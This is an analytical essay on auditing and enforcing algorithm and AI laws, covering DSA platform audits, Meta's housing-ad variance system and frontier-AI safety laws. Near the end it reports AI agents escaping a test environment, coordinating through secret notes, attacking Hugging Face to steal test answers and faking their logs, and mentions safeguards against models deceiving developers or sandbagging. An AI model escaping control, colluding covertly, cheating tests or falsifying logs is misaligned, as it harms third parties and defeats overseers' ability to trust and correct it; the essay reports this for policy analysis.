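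The assessment weighs the benefits of the processing against the risks to people's privacy and describes the safeguards. An earlier draft would have prohibited processing whose risks outweighed its benefits. The final rules instead make restricting or prohibiting such processing the goal of the assessment, which leaves more to the company's judgment.

From April 2028, businesses must report to the agency every year how many assessments they completed for each type of activity and which categories of personal information the assessments involved. A senior executive must confirm under penalty of perjury that the report is true. Businesses do not have to submit the full assessments unless the agency or the state attorney general demands them, and then they have 30 days to comply. They must keep each assessment for at least five years.

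The agency could use these filings to find some missing assessments. Californian businesses have to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions. If a lender publishes such a notice but reports no assessments for that activity, the agency has good reason to ask for an explanation. If a company files nothing and publishes no notice, the agency has no such clue, although it could start by checking large companies in lending or recruitment. The agency also can't tell from the filings whether companies did their assessments properly, so it will have to read some of the full documents.

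### Cost, breadth and federal pressure

The sponsors of the bill that rewrote Colorado's 2024 act wanted to protect consumers without being "onerous" for business, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The law blog Byte Back (2026) lists the main criticisms of the 2024 act as its broad scope, the burden on businesses and uncertainty about compliance. The people who rewrote the act did not describe the change as a response to assessments that nobody could check. No company had yet had to produce an assessment, so there was no record of bad ones.

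If a company can't tell what reasonable care requires, a regulator will also have trouble deciding whether it took enough. Colorado could have addressed both problems by specifying a test or an assessment format. Instead, it removed the assessments and adopted a new definition that makes coverage harder to check, which suggests that checkability was not the main concern.

Federal pressure probably mattered, but it can't explain how the retreat began. Polis voiced his reservations in May 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. Trump criticised Colorado's act in an executive order in December 2025 and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The working group had probably started by then, because the Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* dates its work to the six months before the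 bill passed in May. The group's draft without yearly assessments came out a month before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have encouraged legislators to finish quickly, but the 30 June start date would have done so too.

The governor's own views are difficult to separate from the federal campaign. EPIC notes that Polis publicly supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which Colorado's attorney general opposed. Federal pressure continued after the repeal. In July, the law firm Arnold & Porter reported in *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission considered the narrower law inadequate too.

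In the EU, uncertainty about what compliance meant played a larger part. The Commission justified the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards, which were supposed to show companies how to meet the act's requirements. This problem falls under the second of the five questions, what standard applies. But those standards mostly concern how developers build and test high-risk systems. Article 27 depends more on a questionnaire, and it was postponed as part of a wider delay. The amendments were also part of a package meant to reduce the cost of regulation.

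Cost was also a major concern in California. The privacy agency itself estimated that an earlier draft, which included cybersecurity audits, would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year, and Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency about the expense. The agency narrowed the definition of automated technology but kept the risk assessments, so concern about cost need not lead to repeal.

Trade groups now cite California's narrower definition when they lobby Colorado. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, objected to the range of financial services covered and called the act a financial regulation "disguised as an ADMT [automated decision-making technology] law". The department's choice of Standard 2 partly addresses these complaints because it gives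 weight to a reviewer's expertise and authority, much as California does.

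## Audits with more access: large platforms in the EU and Meta's housing advertisements

Colorado's 2024 act, California's privacy rules and the EU's AI Act all relied on companies to assess their own software. Two other schemes used outside reviewers and gave them more access. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires annual outside audits of the largest online platforms. In the United States, a 2022 court settlement limited how far the audience for a housing advertisement on Facebook or Instagram could differ from the people eligible to see it. Both schemes date from before New York began enforcing its hiring law, and neither was a response to it.

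### What the EU's auditors can see

The DSA's strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and publishes the list, so outsiders know which companies owe an audit and can see when one is missing. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, designating ChatGPT as a search engine.

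Under Article 37, each company hires and pays an independent auditor. The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, or sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit. The company has to give the auditor access to all relevant data, including data about its algorithms, as Holznagel (2025) notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. Some auditors of New York's hiring tools, by contrast, had to argue with vendors for basic records.

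*Auditing* here has its accounting meaning. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) quotes the required standard as "a reasonable level of assurance", which also applies to a company's annual accounts. The auditor must have high but not absolute confidence, based on evidence it has tested. Under the weaker standard of limited assurance, an auditor reports only that nothing it saw suggested a problem.

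The audit ends in an opinion on whether the company met its duties. Article 37(4), reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows three opinions: positive, positive with comments, and negative. With either of the last two, the auditor has to recommend specific measures and a timeframe. The company then has a month to adopt an audit implementation report. It can reject a recommendation, but has to explain why and describe any alternative. Companies must publish the audit report and the implementation report each year, according to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, though they can remove confidential information from the public versions.

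### Almost every platform failed

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest count of the results. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

| Overall opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| No opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Reports | 19 | 23 |

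Two more platforms, Temu and XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025.

These overall opinions are a poor guide to how well a platform complies. A platform has dozens of separate duties, and failing one is generally enough for a negative overall opinion. Auditors gave a negative opinion on only 6% of individual duties in 2025, down from 11% the year before. Even these failures can be minor. In the audit report on Google Play that Google (2025) published, the negative category includes duties the company partly met and faults it had already fixed.

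The opinions are also hard to compare. X had no negative opinion on any individual duty in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative opinion overall because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same situation and gave no overall opinion. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 but the highest share of negative opinions of any platform in 2025. The only fully positive report went to Stripchat, a pornography site. For these two sites, the auditors gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty in the article, so one failure counted several times against Wikipedia.

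Platforms may well have improved, but the fall from 11% to 6% doesn't prove it, because the percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If one auditor gives a negative opinion on a duty and the next gives none, the percentage falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

### Open-ended duties are hard to fail

Auditors were much more willing to fail platforms on some duties than on others, as KPMG's figures for 2025 show:

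| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess the service's systemic risks each year | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

An auditor can test the first duty by sampling reports and checking whether the platform replied, when, and what it said. The other two, from Articles 34 and 35, cover risks to elections, fundamental rights and public health, among other things. Albert (2025) points out in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that these duties have no settled benchmarks.

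Albert read all 19 reports from the first round and found that, on systemic risk, auditors had mostly checked procedures, such as whether the platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. The audit results may therefore not mean that platforms are better at assessing risks than at sending notifications. Platforms also have to do an extra assessment before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies for deciding when to do one. These auditors did not say whether any particular launch had needed one, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

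Auditors avoided interpreting even fairly simple terms. Holznagel found that Ernst & Young (EY), which audited Facebook, copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where it had them. Under its contract with Facebook, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours, for example, and EY used that definition as the test. But the reports made such definitions public, so a regulator or a user can now argue that 72 hours is too long.

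The auditors also made limited use of their access to algorithms. EY inspected documentation and code at YouTube to confirm that the main factors behind recommendations matched the company's public description, but gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their reports on other platforms. Holznagel considers this a retreat from one of the DSA's main promises, since recommendation systems may spread disinformation or encourage addictive use.

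Because so little is settled, people can interpret the same round of reports quite differently. KPMG concluded that risk assessment frameworks had matured in 2025. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change in what platforms reported about elections and civic debate. Both may be right, because a company can improve its paperwork without learning much more about the risk.

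### X changes its auditor

EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully with its audit, but it reached no conclusion on 14 provisions because the Commission was investigating the company. An industry group of accounting firms had advised its members to do this in many cases because the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel argues that Article 37 contains no such exception.

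X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, went against the industry's advice and gave negative opinions on parts of Articles 34 and 35, even though the Commission was already investigating how X managed systemic risks. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X also told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, but did not produce it.

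X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which belonged to the industry group and reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Among the 19 services in both rounds, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Companies can have good reasons to do so, and some EU rules require it periodically.

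Auditors gave negative opinions to nearly every client, despite the common complaint that platforms pay for these audits. X's case suggests that the power to choose the auditor matters more than who pays, because X could replace a critical firm with one whose professional guidance made silence likely. Even if the platform still paid, a regulator could reduce that risk by choosing the auditor itself or by requiring the company to justify any change.

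### What the Commission did with the reports

The Commission has used the reports mainly as a source of information. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators reviewed the first round of risk assessments and audits to identify the most common risks. They published a second report on systemic risks in July 2026, according to Civility Bureau's *Towards Continuous Intelligence on Online Risks* (2026).

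The audits seem to have mattered less for enforcement. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information and 15 investigations by January 2026. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine for X. The Commission had opened the X case in December 2023, about a year before the first audits came out, and based the fine on its own findings about transparency. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed whether auditors may withhold opinions during an investigation.

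The third round of reports came out in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them long and often hard to understand, and built an AI tool to help people search them. Nobody appears to have published a count of the new opinions by early December. The Commission has asked for evidence on how well the DSA works. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) lists complaint systems and codes of conduct among the subjects of that request, but not audits.

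### How Meta measures the gap

In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of discriminating in who saw housing advertisements. A landlord can aim an advertisement at everyone in a city, but Meta's software decides who sees it, partly by predicting who will click. Meta settled within days and agreed to build a system it called the Variance Reduction System. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

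The system compares two groups. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people who see this particular one. For each group by sex or estimated race, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the two shares as follows:

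- Eligible share = the group's views of all advertisements in the past 30 days ÷ all such views by the eligible audience
- Delivered share = the group's views of this advertisement ÷ all views of it
- Variance = half the sum of the gaps between the two shares, ignoring plus and minus signs

Suppose an advertisement for a flat has had 1,000 views:

| Estimated race | Eligible share | Delivered share | Gap |
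|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 32% | 12 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 2 |
| White | 50% | 38% | 12 |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 |

The gaps add up to 28 percentage points. This sum counts each misplaced view twice, once for the group that got too many and once for the group that got too few, so it is halved to give a variance of 14%. To match the eligible audience, 140 of the 1,000 views would have had to go to people in other groups.

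Meta can narrow the gap through the auction that decides which advertisement a user sees. Each advertisement's value in the auction is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for quality. Meta's software normally sets the bid from the advertiser's budget, and the new system raises or lowers that bid to bring the delivered shares closer to the eligible ones. It keeps measuring the variance and adjusting the bids while the advertisement runs.

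### Eight targets and a reviewer

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on what share of housing advertisements had to stay below a variance of 10% and of 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares these targets with the results for May to August 2024:

| Variance | Target, 300 or more views | Result | Target, over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
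| Sex, up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. If the variance for the flat's advertisement fell from 14% to 7%, the advertisement would count towards the 10% target for race but not the 5% target.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Guidehouse received totals for each advertisement, recalculated the variance and compared the share of advertisements below each limit with the share Meta reported. In this round the results matched exactly.

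The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right, because Guidehouse had no records of individual views. The firm did use artificial data it had created to test Meta's methods, including the way Meta estimates race from a person's surname and postcode. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a group, but considered Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable. Meta also added random noise to some figures to protect privacy. Imana and colleagues point out that this noise would make it harder to tell whether a discrepancy indicated a false report.

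### What $20 advertisements revealed

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They bought pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. Because Meta can reject unlabelled housing advertisements, they used six advertisements for other things, including a hair product, golf, universities and insurance. They built audiences from North Carolina voter records, which include race and sex, and ran each advertisement for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Testing six advertisements for two characteristics on three audiences produced 36 pairs, with a total budget of $1,440.

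The system reduced the racial gap. Without it, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% for most of the advertisements.

One step in this test is circular. The researchers couldn't see what share of the eligible audience was Black, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the advertisements run with the system on, which assumes that the system works. Those advertisements were bound to look fairly close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate. Black users made up about 43% of the people on the researchers' lists whom Meta could match to an account, close to the advertisements' average of 42%.

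None of the eight targets measured how the reduction affected advertisements' reach or cost. With the system on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the gap between the two groups narrowed, but both saw less of the advertisement. Guidehouse could not have noticed the higher cost, because Meta gave it no information on costs.

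The researchers then divided the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and ran a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of tests, these campaigns reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them. But the experiment suggests that the higher cost came from Meta's design and that fairness didn't require it.

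The targets left other gaps. They count views rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They also give every advertisement the same weight. Up to 19% of advertisements with over 1,000 views could exceed the 10% limit for race, and Meta could meet the target even if those were the advertisements with the most views. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the 19% with the most views received 79% of all views. The researchers had no evidence that Meta took advantage of this, and views may be distributed differently among housing advertisements.

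Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it had no binding targets. The results there were much weaker:

| Label on the hair-product advertisement | Share of views by Black users |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| None | 60–65% |

The figures are rough because they come from testing one product on three audiences. But they suggest the binding targets made a difference, since Meta described the system as the same in all three areas.

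### After the settlement

The court's oversight ran until 27 June 2026, under the terms the Justice Department announced in 2023. As of early December 2026, neither Meta nor the department appears to have said publicly whether the system is still running. The department's case page lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024. Checks every four months should have produced about five more by June 2026, but the page dates from January 2025.

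Meta still had a special category for housing advertisements in late August, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. This shows only that advertisers still have to label these advertisements. Researchers could learn more by repeating the paired test. If the label no longer changed who saw an advertisement, that would probably mean Meta had switched the system off or weakened it. Researchers could not show a breach of the targets, though, because the agreement containing them has ended.

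The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but the federal government has been retreating from cases about unintended discrimination. Fourteen states stressed in the State Attorneys General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that their own laws against such discrimination remain in force. One of those states could seek a similar agreement with Meta.

### A precise target or a broad duty

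Meta's targets were numerical, so there was little to dispute about whether it had met them. For example, if the target was for 90.2% of housing advertisements to meet a standard and only 89% did, Meta would have missed it, and Guidehouse would not have needed to decide what fairness means. The duty of platforms to take "reasonable" measures against systemic risks has no numerical threshold, and most auditors avoided setting one, despite their much wider access to data.

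But the EU's broad duty can cover problems that nobody anticipated. If a platform reduced a racial gap by showing housing advertisements to fewer people of every race, an EU auditor could ask whether that was a reasonable and effective measure. Guidehouse's job was to verify whether Meta met the eight targets, and Meta could meet them all without showing the advertisements to any more people.

Lawmakers can keep a broad duty and add benchmarks as they learn more. The DSA's duty to protect minors is also open-ended, and in July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on it. KPMG expects auditors to use these guidelines as their main benchmark. Auditors could then identify a platform that falls short of the guidelines, and the Commission could still act against a risk the guidelines omit.

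Meta's targets could have been broader too. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of views, setting separate targets for large and small advertisements, and requiring that the total number of views not fall. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, suggests asking users which housing, job and credit advertisements they want, instead of relying on the platform's predictions. Because any new targets may have gaps of their own, a future settlement could also let the reviewer buy test advertisements and report side effects, as the researchers did on a budget of $1,440.

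## What frontier AI laws require and what outsiders can check

The developers of the most capable AI models mostly set their own targets, whereas Meta had to meet targets it had negotiated with the Justice Department. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all call for a frontier developer to have a safety framework that states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels. Outsiders can read many of these frameworks and spot vague promises, but to check whether a company kept its promises, they usually need records that only the company has.

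### Three laws with similar duties

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law written specifically for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required a kill switch and yearly third-party audits, as Mission Local recounts. SB 53 requires neither. Under it, a large developer must:

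- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
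- send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally; and
- make no materially false or misleading statement about those risks or about its compliance with the framework.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law. The main differences are a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules.

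The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks they pose and report serious incidents. The act includes little detail on how to do this. The detail is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign that summer, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

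| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, with the same two thresholds | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations |
| What standard applies? | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | General duties in the act; a voluntary code and the developer's own risk limits |
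| What evidence exists? | Public frameworks and model reports; confidential reports to the state | Public frameworks and model reports; incident reports to the state | Full frameworks and model reports for the regulator; some public summaries |
| Who checks it? | The attorney general | The new office and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| What happens on failure? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

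### Counting operations

The thresholds in the first row are amounts of computing power, counted as the total number of calculations used to train a model. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations is below the American threshold and well above the European one. If its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the American laws apply. Developers rarely publish these totals, so an outsider would have to estimate them from the number of chips and the length of training.

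This matters less than it might, because very few companies can afford to train such models, and most of them have revenue far above $500 million. New York has opened a register for large developers. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. Coverage is uncertain in edge cases, such as a company that modifies someone else's open model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the questions California still has to settle.

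### Companies write the standard

California's *SB 53* requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, including the use of national and international standards. The developer also has to explain how it defines dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. The law doesn't set the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, so a company could comply by choosing a very high level and publishing it.

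The European code is somewhat stricter. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. But signatories still propose how much of each risk is acceptable.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. *Trust but Verify* argues that developers hold much of the relevant expertise and that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to fix good rules in advance. (One member of the report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.) Under SB 53, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. The disclosures should help lawmakers write better rules later. Verification is the weak point, because SB 53 gives California no routine way to inspect a developer.

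A developer can also change its standard. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, urged Anthropic to reverse what it called a "walk-back" of the company's commitments to pause in version 3.0 of its framework. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes them with its reasons. Outsiders can compare the two versions line by line, which they often couldn't do with New York's bias audits, but they can't hold the company to the old version.

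### What goes to officials

The public sees less than the regulator. In California, according to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain incident reports through a public records request. The state may share them with legislators and the governor after removing trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it hears about. Developers can redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years.

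Signatories of the European code send the AI Office their frameworks and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may get less information in Europe than in California, although the regulator gets more.

Employees are another source of evidence. SB 53 forbids retaliation against those who report a serious danger or a breach of the act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. Suppose an engineer who trains models learns that her company skipped a promised test. California's general whistleblower law should protect her if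 she reports this as a breach of SB 53, but her position is much weaker if she reports a danger that breaks no law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees depend on the state's labour law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Enforcement and fines

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In New York, a new office will enforce some provisions and the attorney general others, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The office can also approve federal rules as a substitute for the state's incident reporting. Neither law requires an outside audit, though Illinois will from 2028. The EU has the strongest powers on paper, because its AI Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, get access to a model and test it.

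A $1 million fine is about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The European maximum for the same developer would be $600 million. A state could charge several violations at once, and a public finding that a company had broken its own safety promises might hurt the company more than the fine. Still, the American penalties alone give a large developer little reason to delay a valuable model.

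### What an outsider can confirm

Some of these duties are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a large developer has posted a framework on its website and whether it published a model's report by the model's release date. A reader who saved the old framework can tell when the company changes it. If a developer known to be covered publishes nothing, its silence is strong evidence of a breach. A missing bias audit in New York usually proves nothing, because the employer may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, a problem known as null compliance.

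The deadline for reporting an incident is harder to check. The state knows when the report arrived, but the 15 days run from when the developer discovered the incident. A company that reports on 2 April and says it discovered the incident on 20 March appears to have met the deadline, with 13 days elapsed. If an internal message shows that its engineers knew on 10 March, the report took 23 days and was late. The state would need the message to know that, and the public would see neither the message nor the report.

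It is even harder for outsiders to check whether a company's tests were good enough. A published score shows how a model did on a test, but the model may have done badly because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. To find out, another team would have to repeat the tests with similar access. To check that a company followed its whole framework, outsiders would also need internal records of what it decided and when.

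### Grades from public documents

Several groups have nevertheless scored developers from the outside. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight promises that companies made to the US government in 2023 into a detailed rubric and applied it to 16 companies' public disclosures. The companies averaged 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. They did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this measure, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

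A zero on this scale means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would get the same score as one with no security. Because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, public documents are probably a poorer guide to this commitment than to any of the others.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies. In December 2025 the panel graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. The highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades measure companies against the panel's view of good practice as well as their own promises, so a low grade doesn't show that a company broke a promise. In July 2026 the institute praised the detail of Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's external testing. It also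 advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, which would make the framework easier to check.

### Tracing one promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". To prove that it kept this promise for a particular model, someone would need to establish five things:

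| What has to be established | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model reached High | Test results, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities | OpenAI, with a summary in public |
| The safeguards were running at launch | Dated system settings and logs | OpenAI |
| The safeguards worked | Results of attempts to get around them, including successful ones | OpenAI and any outside testers |
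| The remaining risk was small enough | The limit OpenAI used and its reasons | OpenAI |
| The decision came before the release | A dated record of the decision, and the release date | OpenAI; the release date is public |

The fourth row is the main difficulty. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and an internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called the standard for High safeguards vague. An investigator with every record in the table could show that the group met, read the test results and approved the release, but would have trouble showing that the group was wrong.

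A more specific promise might be that, before release, an outside laboratory will make 1,000 attempts to get around the safeguards and no more than ten will succeed. The laboratory's report would then largely show whether the company had kept its promise. A company can prepare for a known test, and real attackers will try other methods, but the limit would still give the investigator something to compare the evidence with.

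The promise about Critical models is harder to check because it also applies during development. *Path to Astra* concludes that OpenAI's Astra model had reached Critical for cybersecurity, and says that the company's safeguards had to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users. OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing a result that brought it stricter duties. But outsiders have no release date or finished product to judge an internal experiment by, and they may not know it took place.

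### The first alleged breach

The first public allegation that a developer had broken its own framework came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach High for cybersecurity, though the safety report published with it, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, presents this classification as a precaution.

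The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

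OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Citing indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, it said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It also said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

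The dispute is over what the framework required and whether the model had long-range autonomy. Anyone can read the framework and form a view on the first question, and a small group without inside access did so within days of the release. That is an achievement of the law. The second question depends on a measurement that OpenAI admits it can't yet make definitively. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed long-range autonomy among its research categories, for which the company was still developing threat models and advanced tests. So on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on a condition that had no established test, and the company itself decided whether the model met it.

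The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, not alongside it. This seems right whichever reading of the rule is better, because a company that can explain what its framework means as it releases a model will rarely break that framework. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

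The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### An attack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had escaped OpenAI's test environment. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret notes, and some 700 joined the attack. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and they faked parts of their activity logs.

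At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or
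- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

No deaths or injuries were reported, which rules out the first and third, and the damage was evidently far below $1 billion. The fourth is less clear. The agents were taking a hacking test, and faking logs is a form of deception, so much depends on whether the episode showed a "materially increased" risk. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but a developer or official could reasonably have reached the opposite one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

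New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference because the state's definition, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, has the same tests for loss of control and deception. The European code sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. That category might have covered the attack, but the report would have gone to the AI Office, not the public.

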